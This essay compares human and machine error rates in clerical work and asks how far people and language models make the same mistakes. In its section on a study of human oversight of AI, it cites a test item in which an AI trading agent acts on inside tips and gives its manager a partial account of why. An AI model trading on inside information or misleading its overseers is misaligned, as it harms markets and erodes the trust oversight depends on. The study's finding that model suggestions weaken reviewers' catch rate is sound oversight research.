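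These figures could change what the invoice firm should do. In the earlier example, the clerk got 2% of fields wrong when typing from scratch, but only 0.4% were wrong after the clerk checked the model's entries. At the pooled rate for single entry, the clerk would get only 0.29% wrong when typing from scratch, and the firm's ledger would be more accurate without the model. However, invoices come in hundreds of layouts, and deciding which of two totals to enter is more like abstraction than copying from a standard form. At the abstraction rate of 6.57%, the clerk would do much worse than the model alone. The published averages don't show which arrangement is best, so the firm would have to test its own clerk on its own invoices.

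### People and a scanner on the same forms

*Quality of Data Entry Using Single Entry, Double Entry and Automated Forms* (Paulsen, Overgaard and Lauritsen, 2012) compared single entry by one typist, double entry by two typists and automated scanning on the same 398 questionnaires, from 200 Danish patients who had had a hip replacement. On 21,608 check-box fields, single entry produced eight errors, double entry one and the scanner one. The scanner was therefore as accurate as double entry and significantly more accurate than single entry. On 297 fields for handwritten numbers, single entry produced two errors, double entry one and the scanner three, which is too few to tell the methods apart.

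Paulsen and colleagues counted every box as a field, although a question with five boxes has only one answer. The eight single-entry errors therefore amount to 0.04% of fields, 0.17% of questions or 2% of questionnaires. These typists seem about eight times as accurate as those in the pooled studies when errors are counted per field, but less than twice as accurate when errors are counted per question, which is closer to what most people mean by an entry.

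When the scanner could not interpret an answer, it stopped until an operator supplied the right code. This happened for about 20% of the handwritten numbers, but for at most 2.2% of the answers on any check-box scale. The low error rate is therefore for the scanner and operator together, and nobody measured how often the scanner would have erred alone. Paulsen and colleagues checked the original form only when the three methods disagreed, so a mark that all three misread in the same way would have counted as correct.

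### Sorting research papers

Clerical work often involves classifying things as well as copying them. A systematic review tries to find and combine all the research on a question. Reviewers usually start with thousands of search results and read the abstracts, or summaries, to decide which papers deserve a closer look. *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews* (Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues, 2020) examined 329,332 such decisions in 25 reviews at one American centre. The error rate was 10.76% per decision, ranging from 5.76% to 21.11% depending on the subject and the type of question.

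This error rate is less serious than it sounds. Two people screened each abstract independently, and if either voted to include it, the paper went on to a full reading. Wang and colleagues counted a decision as an error if it disagreed with the final list of included papers, so a reviewer who sensibly voted to include a doubtful abstract was counted as wrong if the full paper turned out to be unsuitable. About 18% of papers survived the first stage, but only about 5.5% made the final list. Each of the other 12.5% must have received at least one of its two possible votes to include. False inclusions were therefore at least 6% of all decisions and more than half of the errors, and most of them led only to a few minutes' extra reading.

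The remaining errors, in which a reviewer rejected a paper that belonged in the review, are more serious. They are also undercounted, because nobody found out when both reviewers wrongly rejected an abstract.

The total error rate is a poor measure of skill here. Only about 5.5% of the papers belonged on the final list, so a reviewer who rejected every abstract without reading it would have an error rate of about 5.5%, half that of the real reviewers, but would miss every paper that belonged. Wang and colleagues suggest that a program with error rates similar to people's may be good enough to replace one of the two reviewers. That is reasonable if the program matches people on wrongful rejections, but matching them on total errors would be weak evidence that it could replace a reviewer.

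### Spreadsheets

Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii has collected research on human error for decades, especially in spreadsheets. *Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008) sorts tasks by how much thought they take. People perform mechanical actions such as typing with 99.5% to 99.8% accuracy. Accuracy falls to between 95% and 98% for tasks that need some thought, such as writing a sentence, a line of code or a spreadsheet formula.

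In *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, Panko (2016) reports that an average of 3.9% of cells were wrong in 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people built spreadsheets alone. Professional programmers make errors at a similar rate, with between 1.9% and 3.7% of lines containing an error in four large collections of code inspections from industry.

An error can spread further in a spreadsheet than in a database because spreadsheet cells depend on each other. A wrong formula near the top of a budget can make the total at the bottom wrong, while a wrong field in a patient database leaves the other fields intact. If a total depends on 25 cells and each has a 3.9% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 63%. With 100 cells, it is 98%. Panko lists 85 working spreadsheets that auditors or other inspectors examined closely, in most cases for a commercial audit,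 and 94% of them contained errors. Companies may be more inclined to pay for an audit when they already suspect a problem, so the 94% may overstate how common errors are. It also doesn't measure how much money was at stake.

Many of these mistakes have nothing to do with typing. In one experiment, 45% of the errors were mistakes of logic, 31% were omissions and only 23% were mechanical. In another, omissions accounted for 53% of the errors. Participants were told that crews of two would work three eight-hour days to build a wall, and they kept forgetting to multiply by the number of people, days or hours. A clerk who compared the numbers on the screen with those in the instructions would miss these omissions, because the numbers that had been entered would all match.

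Practice seems to help less than one would hope. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008), another of Panko's reviews, describes an experiment that found no significant difference between undergraduates, business students with little spreadsheet experience and business students with at least 250 hours of it. Working in groups looks more promising. In another experiment, undergraduates working alone got 5.6% of cells wrong, compared with 3.8% for pairs and 1.9% for groups of four. But there were only 11 groups of four, and seven of their spreadsheets still contained an error.

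### Tax returns

For a 2014 report, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, posed as customers and visited 19 randomly chosen paid tax preparers. *Paid Tax Return Preparers* found that only two of the 19 calculated the right refund. The other refunds ranged from $52 too little to $3,718 too much. Twelve preparers left out income, such as cash tips, that did not appear on the employer's tax form. GAO warns that 19 visits are too few to generalise from.

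GAO's *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2026) cites an estimate from IRS audits for 2006 to 2009 that 60% of returns by paid preparers and 50% of self-prepared returns contained errors. People with complicated finances are probably more likely to hire a preparer, so the difference does not show that hiring one makes a return worse. In most states, though, anyone can prepare returns for pay without passing an exam, and more than half a million registered preparers have no professional credentials.

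Most of the large gap between the 60% error rate and the rates for spreadsheets or data entry comes from counting errors per return rather than per entry. If a return requires 50 separate entries or judgements and each has a 1.8% chance of being wrong, about 60% of returns will contain an error. The 1.8% rate is in line with Panko's figures for tasks that need some thought.

Not all incorrect returns are honest mistakes. In 2008 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the tax authority, ran a similar test on unlicensed preparers. According to The Tax Adviser, investigators attributed 11 of the 17 incorrect returns to human error or a misreading of the law, and the other six to wilful or reckless misstatements. Anyone comparing preparers with a machine has to decide whether to count those six. A false return can harm the customer whatever the preparer's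 motive, but better training or a second look would do little to stop deliberate fraud.

A recent test by the Center for Taxpayer Rights, a nonprofit that wants preparers regulated, suggests that little has changed. Thomson Reuters' *New report fuels calls to regulate uncredentialed tax preparers* says that testers visited preparers without credentials 53 times and received 25 returns, which were consistently incorrect. The worst problems involved self-employment. Journal of Accountancy's *Uncredentialed tax preparer errors included fictitious deductions, review shows* reports that preparers left out cash income and estimated or invented deductions. They also failed to ask basic questions about the customer's household. Checking the arithmetic would miss these errors because they come from failing to find out the facts.

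The tax authority's own staff make mistakes too. TIGTA (2026) describes 91 unannounced visits to the authority's walk-in help centres during the 2025 filing season. CPA Practice Advisor's *TIGTA Made 91 Surprise Visits to IRS Taxpayer Assistance Centers* reports that on 20 of those visits, employees gave a wrong answer to a question about recovering a share of a refund that had gone towards a spouse's old tax debt. The investigators asked only one of three questions on each visit and could not get into some of the centres, so they asked this question fewer than 91 times and the error rate was above 22%.

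### Food benefits

The payment error rate for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) may be the largest regular measurement of clerical accuracy in the United States. SNAP helps poor households buy food, and state caseworkers decide who qualifies and how much they receive. The U.S. Department of Agriculture, which oversees the program, put the national error rate for fiscal year 2025 at 10.62%, or $10.1 billion (USDA, 2026).

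Chohlas-Wood (2026) explains in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* that the SNAP payment error rate is the amount overpaid or underpaid as a share of all benefits, so a 10% rate doesn't mean that caseworkers get one case in ten wrong. If 100 households should get $300 each and ten of them get $400, then 10% of the cases are wrong but the payment error rate is only 3.3%. The rate also leaves out small discrepancies, which in fiscal year 2024 meant any difference of $56 or less.

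The rate also combines mistakes by the agency with mistakes or concealment by the people who apply. State auditors take a random sample of cases, interview the households again, collect new information and record the cause of each error. If a caseworker mistypes the wages on a pay slip or ignores housing costs that the household reported, the agency is at fault. If the household never mentioned a second job, the caseworker may have made no mistake. The national rate is therefore an upper limit on the agencies' own error rate. If clients caused half of the misspent dollars, for example, the agencies' rate would be about 5.3%. Some states publish this breakdown, and the New Mexico Human Services Department's *SNAP Performance Report* (2024) has a section on whether errors came from the agency or the recipient.

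A program that reads the same application as the caseworker will also miss the second job, and so will a supervisor who signs off the case. Somebody has to ask the household or check another source, such as employers' payroll records.

### Checking other people's work

The argument for a human final say depends more on how often people notice someone else's mistakes (the catch rate, *d*) than on how often they make their own. Most of the evidence suggests that people are much better at doing careful work than at finding errors in it.

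Garza and colleagues cite studies of human inspection in other fields, including factory inspection and the reading of chest X-rays, with error rates between 16.4% and 30%. If those errors are all misses, the catch rate is 70% to 84%. Panko found an average catch rate of 60% across nine spreadsheet experiments with more than 1,000 participants in total. The 70% rate assumed for the invoice clerk is therefore plausible, though a little high for complicated work.

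The average hides large differences between errors. Panko describes an experiment in which experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 planted errors. Fewer than 60% of them caught even the simplest one. Half of the errors had catch rates below 40%, three had rates below 10%, and nobody found all 14. In his earlier review, Panko gives rough catch rates for three types of spreadsheet error:

| Type of error | Example | Catch rate |
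|---|---|---|
| Slip or lapse | Typing a wrong number, pointing to the wrong cell | 85% to 99% |
| Formula | Using the wrong calculation | 40% to 60% |
| Modelling | Leaving something out, misunderstanding the task | About 0% |

Human reviewers are best at catching errors that are easy to see. The pre-tax totals in the invoice example are harder to spot, so the clerk's chance of catching them is probably well below the average.

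When proofreading, people catch 85% to 95% of misspellings that produce a non-word, such as "ther", but only about 70% of those that produce a different word, such as "live" for "love". Panko's earlier review of software inspection reports that people working alone find 40% to 60% of errors in code, while the later one reports 20% to 40%. Groups find 70% to 80%, according to the earlier review. Three people who each find half of the errors would together find 87.5% if their misses were unrelated. The lower figure for groups suggests that inspectors tend to overlook some of the same errors.

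Experience does not help much in finding errors either. Panko cites a study by Galletta and colleagues in which people with more spreadsheet experience finished inspecting sooner but found no more errors.

Several experiments have compared checking data entry by eye with typing the data a second time. In *Preventing human error* (Barchard and Pace, 2011), 195 undergraduates each entered 30 data sheets and either checked them by eye, entered them twice, or did not check them. Those who checked by eye left about 31 times as many errors as those who entered the data twice (2,958% more), and did not do significantly better than those who never checked. Because of these errors, two thirds of the students who checked by eye got a wrong value for a standard measure of a questionnaire's reliability.

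The size of double entry's advantage varies between experiments. In *Double Entry*, Maxim, Curtis and colleagues (2015) gave 101 undergraduates data sheets that had already been entered into a computer with some deliberate errors. Compared with students who typed everything again, those who checked the screen against the paper by eye left 2.4 times as many errors, those who read the sheet aloud to themselves left twice as many, and those who listened to a partner read it left 4.7 times as many. Maxim and colleagues also mention an experiment in which checking by eye or by reading aloud left only 20% more errors than double entry. The ratio can vary greatly when double entry leaves almost no errors, but all three experiments favour typing the data again.

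Someone who retypes a sheet has to read every value, while someone checking it by eye can miss a wrong number that they half expect to see. In double entry, a computer also compares the two versions, so the comparison doesn't depend on a person's attention. However, double entry took 45% longer than checking by eye in Maxim and colleagues' experiment.

Double entry misses many errors, partly because two people can make the same mistake. In a Japanese study that Maxim and colleagues cite, double entry detected 69% of errors, while having a partner read the data aloud detected 39.9%.

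Most participants in the data-entry experiments were students with little practice, so professionals may do better. On the other hand, the students in Maxim and colleagues' experiment knew that the sheets contained errors and only had to find them, while a clerk approving a month's invoices doesn't know whether they contain errors and has other work to do.

These results support premise 3 of the argument up to a point. A person who checks a machine's work will usually catch some errors, and often more than half. But a person who exercises the final say by looking at an entry and approving it is using one of the weakest methods available. The invoice firm would probably catch more errors in risky fields for the same money if it hid the model's answer, had the clerk type the field from the scan, and used a program to flag mismatches.

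### Machines on the same tasks

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has compared how accurately people and machines code workplace injuries. Employers send it descriptions of injuries, such as a nurse hurting her back while lifting a patient, and staff assign each one codes for the occupation, type of injury, part of the body and cause. In a 2017 paper, *Deep Neural Networks for Worker Injury Autocoding*, the bureau's Alexander Measure estimated that a neural network made 39% fewer errors than the manual process. The bureau judged both against a sample of cases that experts had recoded.

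The network learned from codes that people had assigned, including their mistakes. It could still do better than they did because careless slips follow no pattern for it to learn. It would, however, have learned a misunderstanding that most of the coders shared. The bureau did not wait for the program's error rate to approach zero before adopting automatic coding. It now uses automatic coding for most of this work and leaves the cases on which the program is less confident to its staff.

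In July 2025 the software company Column Tax published TaxCalcBench, a test in which language models calculated 51 simplified federal tax returns. The best model got fewer than a third of them completely right. Another company, Penrose, had models keep a real firm's books month by month. The strongest models' figures were close to a human accountant's at first, but their mistakes carried over from one month to the next and accumulated. Models have improved greatly since then, so a firm can't use either result to estimate a current model's error rate.

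The tax test also differs from the undercover visits because the models were given all the facts and only had to do the calculation. Many of the human preparers went wrong earlier, by failing to ask about children or by leaving out cash income. A model could score 100% on the calculation and still file a false return for a customer whose tips nobody asked about. For a fair comparison, the model would have to interview the customer too.

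Chohlas-Wood simulated a system for food benefits in which a language model reads each case file and flags possible mistakes for an experienced reviewer. Adding these flags to a statistical risk score made it about seven times cheaper to reach the same goal than using the risk score alone. But the catch rates in the simulation are assumptions: the model flags 80% of the errors visible in the file, reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they see flagged, and a reviewer without flags has a 50% chance of correcting the errors in whichever part of a case they check. Chohlas-Wood tested other values and reached similar conclusions about cost, but describes generative AI's ability to find these errors as largely unproven.

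### When people are extremely reliable

The error rates above may understate human reliability. *Humans are very reliable agents*, a 2022 essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that American drivers have about one fatal accident per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, one decision in 10 billion is fatal. Commercial pilots cause a fatal crash roughly once in a billion chances, assuming about 40 million flights a year, a handful of fatal crashes and 100 chances per flight to cause one. The essay contrasts these rates with the 99.9% accuracy of the best programs of the time at recognising handwritten digits.

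The essay describes its numbers as rough, and its figure of 100 decisions per mile is a guess. At one decision per mile, the fatal rate would be one in 100 million. Counting smaller units would also lower a typist's error rate. If each field takes ten keystrokes, an error rate of 0.29% per field becomes about one error in 3,400 keystrokes, although the database is no more accurate. Counting a machine's decisions as finely would lower its rate in the same way. Deaths per mile are a much safer measure than errors per decision for comparing a human driver with a self-driving car.

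Several readers also objected that the essay compares two different things. Misreading a digit is an ordinary error, whereas a fatal crash usually happens only when an error goes uncorrected. Drivers drift out of their lane or brake late quite often and nearly always recover, partly because engineers have spent a century designing roads and cars so that a small mistake doesn't kill anyone. Others replied that this doesn't affect the choice between a person and a machine, as long as the person is the one who can make use of those designs.

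The essay is right that an average error rate can hide rare disasters, as the 737 MAX showed. A clerk might get 0.3% of invoice fields wrong but almost never approve a payment of four million euros for a box of envelopes. None of the data-entry studies would show whether a model avoids such mistakes as reliably.

But the reliability of drivers and pilots does not necessarily carry over to office work. A driver who drifts sees the lane markings and steers back within a second, but a wrong account number looks like any other, so a clerk who types one may not find out until the supplier complains that the money never arrived.

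## Whether people and models make the same mistakes

A second judge can correct an error only on an item that the first judge gets wrong and the second gets right. How much the invoice clerk can add to the model therefore depends on which items the clerk gets wrong, as well as how many. If the model and the clerk misread the same smudged digits, the firm pays for a second reading that corrects few errors.

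### When errors overlap

Let *a* be the model's error rate and *b* the clerk's, when each reads the fields without seeing the other's answers. If the errors are independent, the clerk is no more likely to be wrong on a field that the model got wrong than on any other, and both are wrong on a share *ab* of the fields. More generally,

P(both wrong) = *ab* + *φ*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*))

where *φ* (phi) is the correlation between the two sets of errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent, positive if they fall on the same items more often than chance would produce, and 1 if the two judges get exactly the same items wrong. With two error rates of 5%, the formula gives:

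| *φ* | Both wrong | Share of the model's errors that the clerk gets right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 76% |
| 0.41 | 2.2% | 56% |
| 0.6 | 3.1% | 38% |
| 1 | 5% | 0% |

At a *φ* of 0.41, both are wrong on the same case almost nine times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. The middle column also gives the lowest error rate the pair can reach by choosing between their answers, which requires someone to choose correctly every time they differ.

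Values of *φ* are hard to compare across tasks with different error rates. If the model gets 1% of fields wrong and the clerk 5%, *φ* can't exceed about 0.44, the value it reaches when the clerk is wrong on every field the model gets wrong. A *φ* of 0.41 would then mean that the clerk shares 94% of the model's errors, compared with 44% when both error rates are 5%. The share of the model's errors that the clerk doesn't make is more useful for deciding whether to keep the clerk.

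Two judges can also be wrong about the same item in different ways. If the true digit is 5 but the model enters 8 and the clerk types 3, the mismatch prompts someone to look at the scan. The formula counts this as a shared error, but the firm would probably catch it. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so a shared error never shows up as a mismatch.

### Why independence is unlikely

Software engineers have studied this problem for decades. In N-version programming, several programmers separately write a program to the same specification, and a computer compares the outputs. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) dates the method to 1978. It is expensive, but people have started to experiment with it again now that language models can write the versions cheaply. They hope that separately written programs will rarely fail on the same input.

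Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this hope is usually too optimistic. In their model, each input has a difficulty *t*, the share of programmers whose program would fail on it. If two programmers work separately, both of their programs fail on that input with probability *t*². Averaged over all inputs:

P(both fail) = average of *t*² = (average of *t*)² + variance of *t*

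If failures were independent, there would be only the first term. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, so it is positive unless every input is equally hard. Because some inputs are harder than others, even programmers who never speak to each other will tend to fail together more often than independence predicts.

The same applies to clerks. Suppose that half of all fields are easy and half are hard, and that a clerk gets 1% of the easy ones and 9% of the hard ones wrong. The average error rate is 5%, so if errors were independent, two clerks would both be wrong on 0.25% of fields. The true figure is ½ × 0.01² + ½ × 0.09² = 0.41%, about two thirds more.

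The corresponding *φ* is 0.03, so a moderate difference in difficulty produces very little correlation. Difficulty has to be much more uneven for *φ* to reach 0.41. This would happen if clerks got 44% of the fields wrong on the worst 11% of scans and made no errors on the rest.

Small overlaps in mistakes matter a great deal when a system has to be extremely reliable. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical examples, engineers who assumed that programs fail independently would expect a majority vote among five programs to fail less than once in a billion uses, but they would actually need seventeen programs to reach that rate.

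Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that both judges come from the same population, which is not true of a clerk and a language model. Fields that are hard for one may be easy for the other. If the language model got 9% wrong on the fields where clerks get 1% wrong, and 1% wrong on the fields where clerks get 9% wrong, both would be wrong on only 0.09% of fields. Human review would help most in this situation, which is more likely if Schneier and Sanders are right that machines make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes.

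There are also reasons to expect people and models to make the same mistakes. A smudge or a misleading label makes a field harder for any reader, and language models learn from text that contains people's misconceptions. Only measurement can show whether these reasons outweigh the reasons to expect different mistakes.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program to read radar data and decide whether an imaginary missile-defence system should launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 tests to be accepted.

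They then ran every program on a million randomly generated cases and compared the results with those of a program they had good reason to trust. Individually, the students' programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to about 126 such cases. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

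Some pairs of programs had almost completely overlapping failures. One program from Virginia failed 323 times, and a program from Irvine failed on every one of those cases. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably have shared none.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in theory but can fail when a computer rounds the numbers. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, several students remembered that the angle between the points could be zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Working separately did not prevent these shared mistakes, because the students had the same gaps in their understanding of geometry and computer arithmetic.

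The experiment used one small problem, and most of the students had little professional experience. However, the most experienced real-time programmer among them also made several of the shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson decline to generalise to other programs. They conclude that writing several versions may help less than the independence calculation predicts, not that it is useless.

### Two typists

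Double entry roughly indicates how often typists share errors. In the pooled medical studies, one person typing a form got about 0.29% of fields wrong. If two typists erred independently, both would get the same field wrong about 0.0008% of the time (0.0029²). The pooled error rate for double entry was 0.14%, more than 160 times as high.

If shared errors accounted for all of the 0.14%, *φ* would be about 0.48. But the two rates come from different studies with different forms and typists, so the comparison is only suggestive. Some of the errors left after double entry may also arise when the person settling mismatches picks the wrong version. On the other hand, two typists who get the same field wrong in different ways produce a mismatch, so even independent typists would leave an error rate below 0.0008%. The gap is large enough to make independence doubtful, but it doesn't provide a reliable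 estimate of *φ*.

### People and models on the same questions

The most direct evidence about people and language models comes from Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online workers on 3,957 items, in tasks related to overseeing AI. The workers judged, for example, whether a household robot should refuse a request, whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive, and whether statements about other cultures were true. At least three people judged each item under each condition, and the researchers used the most common answer as the human answer.

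Without any help, people were right on 62.5% of items. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, was right on 65.3%. These accuracies and the two rates of disagreement give the whole picture:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **People right** | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| **People wrong** | 15.5% | 22.0% |

People and the model were both wrong on 22% of items, compared with the roughly 13% expected if their errors had been independent. People were still right on more than a third of the items that the model got wrong. Someone who always knew whether to choose the person's answer or the model's would have been right 78.0% of the time, nearly 13 percentage points better than the model alone.

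Shi and colleagues also tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash. On the test items, *φ* was 0.41 between people and a model, and 0.60 between the two models. Always choosing correctly between the two models' answers would have given the right answer on 74.9% of these items, compared with 78% to 79% when choosing between people's answers and either model's. People were less accurate overall than either model, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets. A judge's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness as a second opinion.

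This is good evidence for premise 3, that a person would catch errors the machine leaves, and it shows which errors those might be. When the robot tasks spelled out the objects and actions, people correctly refused 48 unsafe requests that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. But people also refused 15 safe requests that Sonnet correctly accepted, while Sonnet refused only one that people correctly accepted. In messages about insider trading, people cleared 31 honest messages that Sonnet wrongly flagged as deceptive, but missed four deceptive ones that it caught. In these cases, people were more cautious than the model about household dangers and less suspicious of what an AI said about its own trades.

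These figures are a poor guide to ordinary office work, mainly because Shi and colleagues chose tasks that were hard for models. They required a screening model to score below 70%, and they excluded some tasks on which models scored about 96%, where even a perfect person could correct only about 4% of the items. The 12.7% therefore shows only how much people could add on tasks that are hard for models.

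Combining eight datasets probably raises *φ* as well. People and Sonnet were each correct on about 47% of the deception items and about 80% of the robot tasks. Mixing hard and easy tasks makes errors overlap for the reason Eckhardt and Lee identified, so the correlation within a single task could be lower. The human answers also came from groups of three people without particular expertise. A single reviewer might be more or less accurate than such a group, depending on expertise and fatigue.

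### Seeing the model's suggestions

In practice, a reviewer usually sees the machine's answer first. Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of assistance. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, with a short reason for each. In the other, Gemini broke the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about.

Neither Sonnet's suggestions nor Gemini's smaller questions changed people's overall accuracy much, which went from 62.5% to 61.7% with Sonnet and to 64.5% with Gemini. But on the items that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% among people who saw its suggestions. On the items that Gemini got wrong alone, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% among people who saw its questions. People became more accurate on the items that the models got right, which hid these losses in the overall figures.

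Because reviewers were less accurate on Sonnet's errors when they saw suggestions, they could correct far fewer of them. Without suggestions, reviewers were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all items. With suggestions, this fell to about 7%. A manager who looked only at the reviewers' overall accuracy would hardly notice the change.

In one case, an AI trading agent bought shares after receiving inside tips. It told its manager that continued reports of a merger had contributed to its decision, but that it had not acted directly on them. The answer key labels the message as not deceptive because it disclosed the role of the tips. All three people who judged the message without help agreed with the key, but the three who saw Sonnet's suggestions, which included both answers and an argument for each, called it deceptive.

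Shi and colleagues did not establish that they assigned people to the conditions at random, so differences between the groups of workers might explain part of the fall. These differences are unlikely to explain all of it, because accuracy moved in opposite directions depending on whether the model was right. People who simply tried less hard would probably have done worse on both kinds of item.

### Choosing between two answers

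When a human and a model disagree, someone has to decide which is right, and an obvious rule is to go with whichever is more confident. Shi and colleagues tried several such rules in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-model pairing. Even when they picked the rule that worked best on the test items in each combination, the result averaged 0.3 percentage points below using the better of the human or the model for every item.

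Sonnet's stated confidence was not a good enough guide to which of its answers were right. Given one right answer and one wrong answer, Sonnet was more confident in the right one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The amount of agreement among the three people was even less informative, at 64%. On the unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times it was asked in 39 cases where people were right. A rule that relied on this consistency kept the wrong answer in all 39.

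This is a serious problem for tasks where only another opinion can settle a disagreement. Always siding with the person would not solve it, because when people disagreed with Sonnet, they were wrong more often than right.

The invoice firm is in a better position because when the clerk and the model enter different account numbers, someone can look at the scan again or phone the supplier. Most disagreements are then resolved correctly, so the firm can get close to the error rate it would have if all of them were. Human review is likely to be more effective where someone can independently check who is right, even if people and models make the same mistakes just as often.

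### Forecasts that miss in the same direction

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) examines when a person can be sure of benefiting from an AI's advice. Byun and Wilder study numerical predictions, such as the size of an effect in an experiment. The person knows how accurate their own forecasts are and can see how often the AI's forecasts agree with them, but is unsure how accurate the AI is.

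The answer depends on how the errors covary, meaning how strongly they rise and fall together. In the basic version of the model, errors follow a bell curve and larger misses count disproportionately. There is then a way of giving the AI's forecast some positive weight that is certain to help if and only if

*γ* < *δn*

Here *γ* is the highest plausible covariance between the person's errors and the AI's, *δ* is the lowest plausible covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth, and *n* is the share of the variation in the person's forecasts that is noise. If *δ* is 0.5 and *n* is 0.6, the advice is certain to help as long as *γ* is below 0.3. For a better forecaster, whose *n* is 0.2, *γ* must be below 0.1.

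If the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, the condition holds for any imperfect forecaster, provided the AI's forecasts are at least somewhat informative. If they are positively correlated, a forecaster can't be sure whether the AI agrees because both are right or because both made the same mistake. Someone who knew exactly how the AI's forecasts related to the truth could still benefit from any new information in them, however correlated the errors were. Byun and Wilder's condition concerns a guaranteed benefit for someone who doesn't know that relationship.

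The same mathematics applies with the roles reversed. Suppose a firm knows how accurate its model is and wonders whether to give a clerk's estimates some weight. As the model improves, *n* falls, and the clerk's errors have to be closer to independent of the model's for the firm to be sure of a benefit.

Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation between human and model errors on real forecasts, using the OpenAI models GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The correlation was 0.216 for the results of 43 social-science survey experiments and 0.963 for ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events. They also tried instructions intended to make the model err differently from people. Only one of 12 attempts, in which they told the model to take a contrarian view of the survey experiments, produced a negative correlation. The model's forecasts became less accurate, but combining them with the human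 forecasts reduced the squared error by about 6% compared with the human forecasts alone.

The figure of 0.963 deserves little weight. The human experts' forecasts on ForecastBench had an average squared error of 0.514, while answering "50%" to every yes-or-no question would give an error of 0.25. The contrarian instructions, which told the model to give an unreasonable forecast, reduced its error from 0.451 to 0.216. These results suggest either a very unusual set of questions or a problem with the data.

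Correlations between errors on yes-or-no questions are also hard to interpret, because everyone errs in the same direction. If an event happens, everyone who gave it less than 100% was too low, and if it doesn't, everyone who gave it more than 0% was too high. If two people picked probabilities at random, averaging 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points, for events that happen half the time, their errors would have a correlation of 0.86 even though they share no information or bias. The survey experiments don't have this problem because their outcomes are numbers on a scale, so the modest correlation of 0.216 is the more trustworthy result.

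### How alike different models are

Shi and colleagues' *φ* of 0.60 suggests that a firm would gain less from a second model, even one from another company, than from the clerk. Other studies also find that models tend to make the same mistakes.

The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covers more than 350 models. It measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. For 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. For 349 models on another leaderboard, it happened 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random.

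Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did models with the same underlying design. But buying from different companies did not guarantee different mistakes. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared forecasts by three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro's conclusion that the three are effectively "a single oracle with noise" is too strong, because the shared yes-or-no outcomes could produce a high correlation even between unrelated forecasts. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average, which is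 clearer evidence of a common fault. Averaging their forecasts would not remove this error.

People might correct such an error if they didn't make it too. Spiro found that the human forecasters' combined predictions on these questions were much more accurate than any model's. But on questions settled before ChatGPT's release, people's predictions leaned too high or too low by subject in a pattern similar to the models', with a correlation of 0.87. People couldn't have learned this pattern from ChatGPT before its release, so Spiro suggests that the models picked up human biases from their training data. That is plausible, but the comparison rests on only five subject areas, and the resemblance disappeared in questions settled after the release.

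### Whether overlap grows as models improve

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even after allowing for which company made them and, where they had the data, for design and size. If this continues, models will become less effective at checking each other as they become more reliable.

Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of the trend. If the key is wrong on 1% of questions, two perfect models would be marked wrong on exactly those questions, and they would give the same answer to each. As models improve, faults in the key account for a larger share of their recorded errors. Researchers studying how overlap changes would need to check the questions on which the best models agree with each other but not with the key.

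The same concern arises for software that people write. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a possible trade-off in which debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but the versions less diverse. If testing finds the unusual faults first, the remaining faults may be the ones that every programmer tends to make.

Something similar could happen to the clerk. Suppose the model gets 1,000 fields wrong each month, 800 through slips that the clerk would not make and 200 because of smudges that neither can read. If the clerk types all the fields independently and the firm settles every mismatch correctly, the catch rate is 80%. A better model then eliminates 700 of the slips but none of the smudge errors. The clerk now catches 100 of the remaining 300 errors, so the catch rate falls to 33% even though the clerk is as careful as before.

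The clerk's catch rate could also rise. If the new model learned to work out most smudged account numbers from a supplier's earlier invoices but kept making slips, it might make 820 errors, of which the clerk would catch 800, or 98%.

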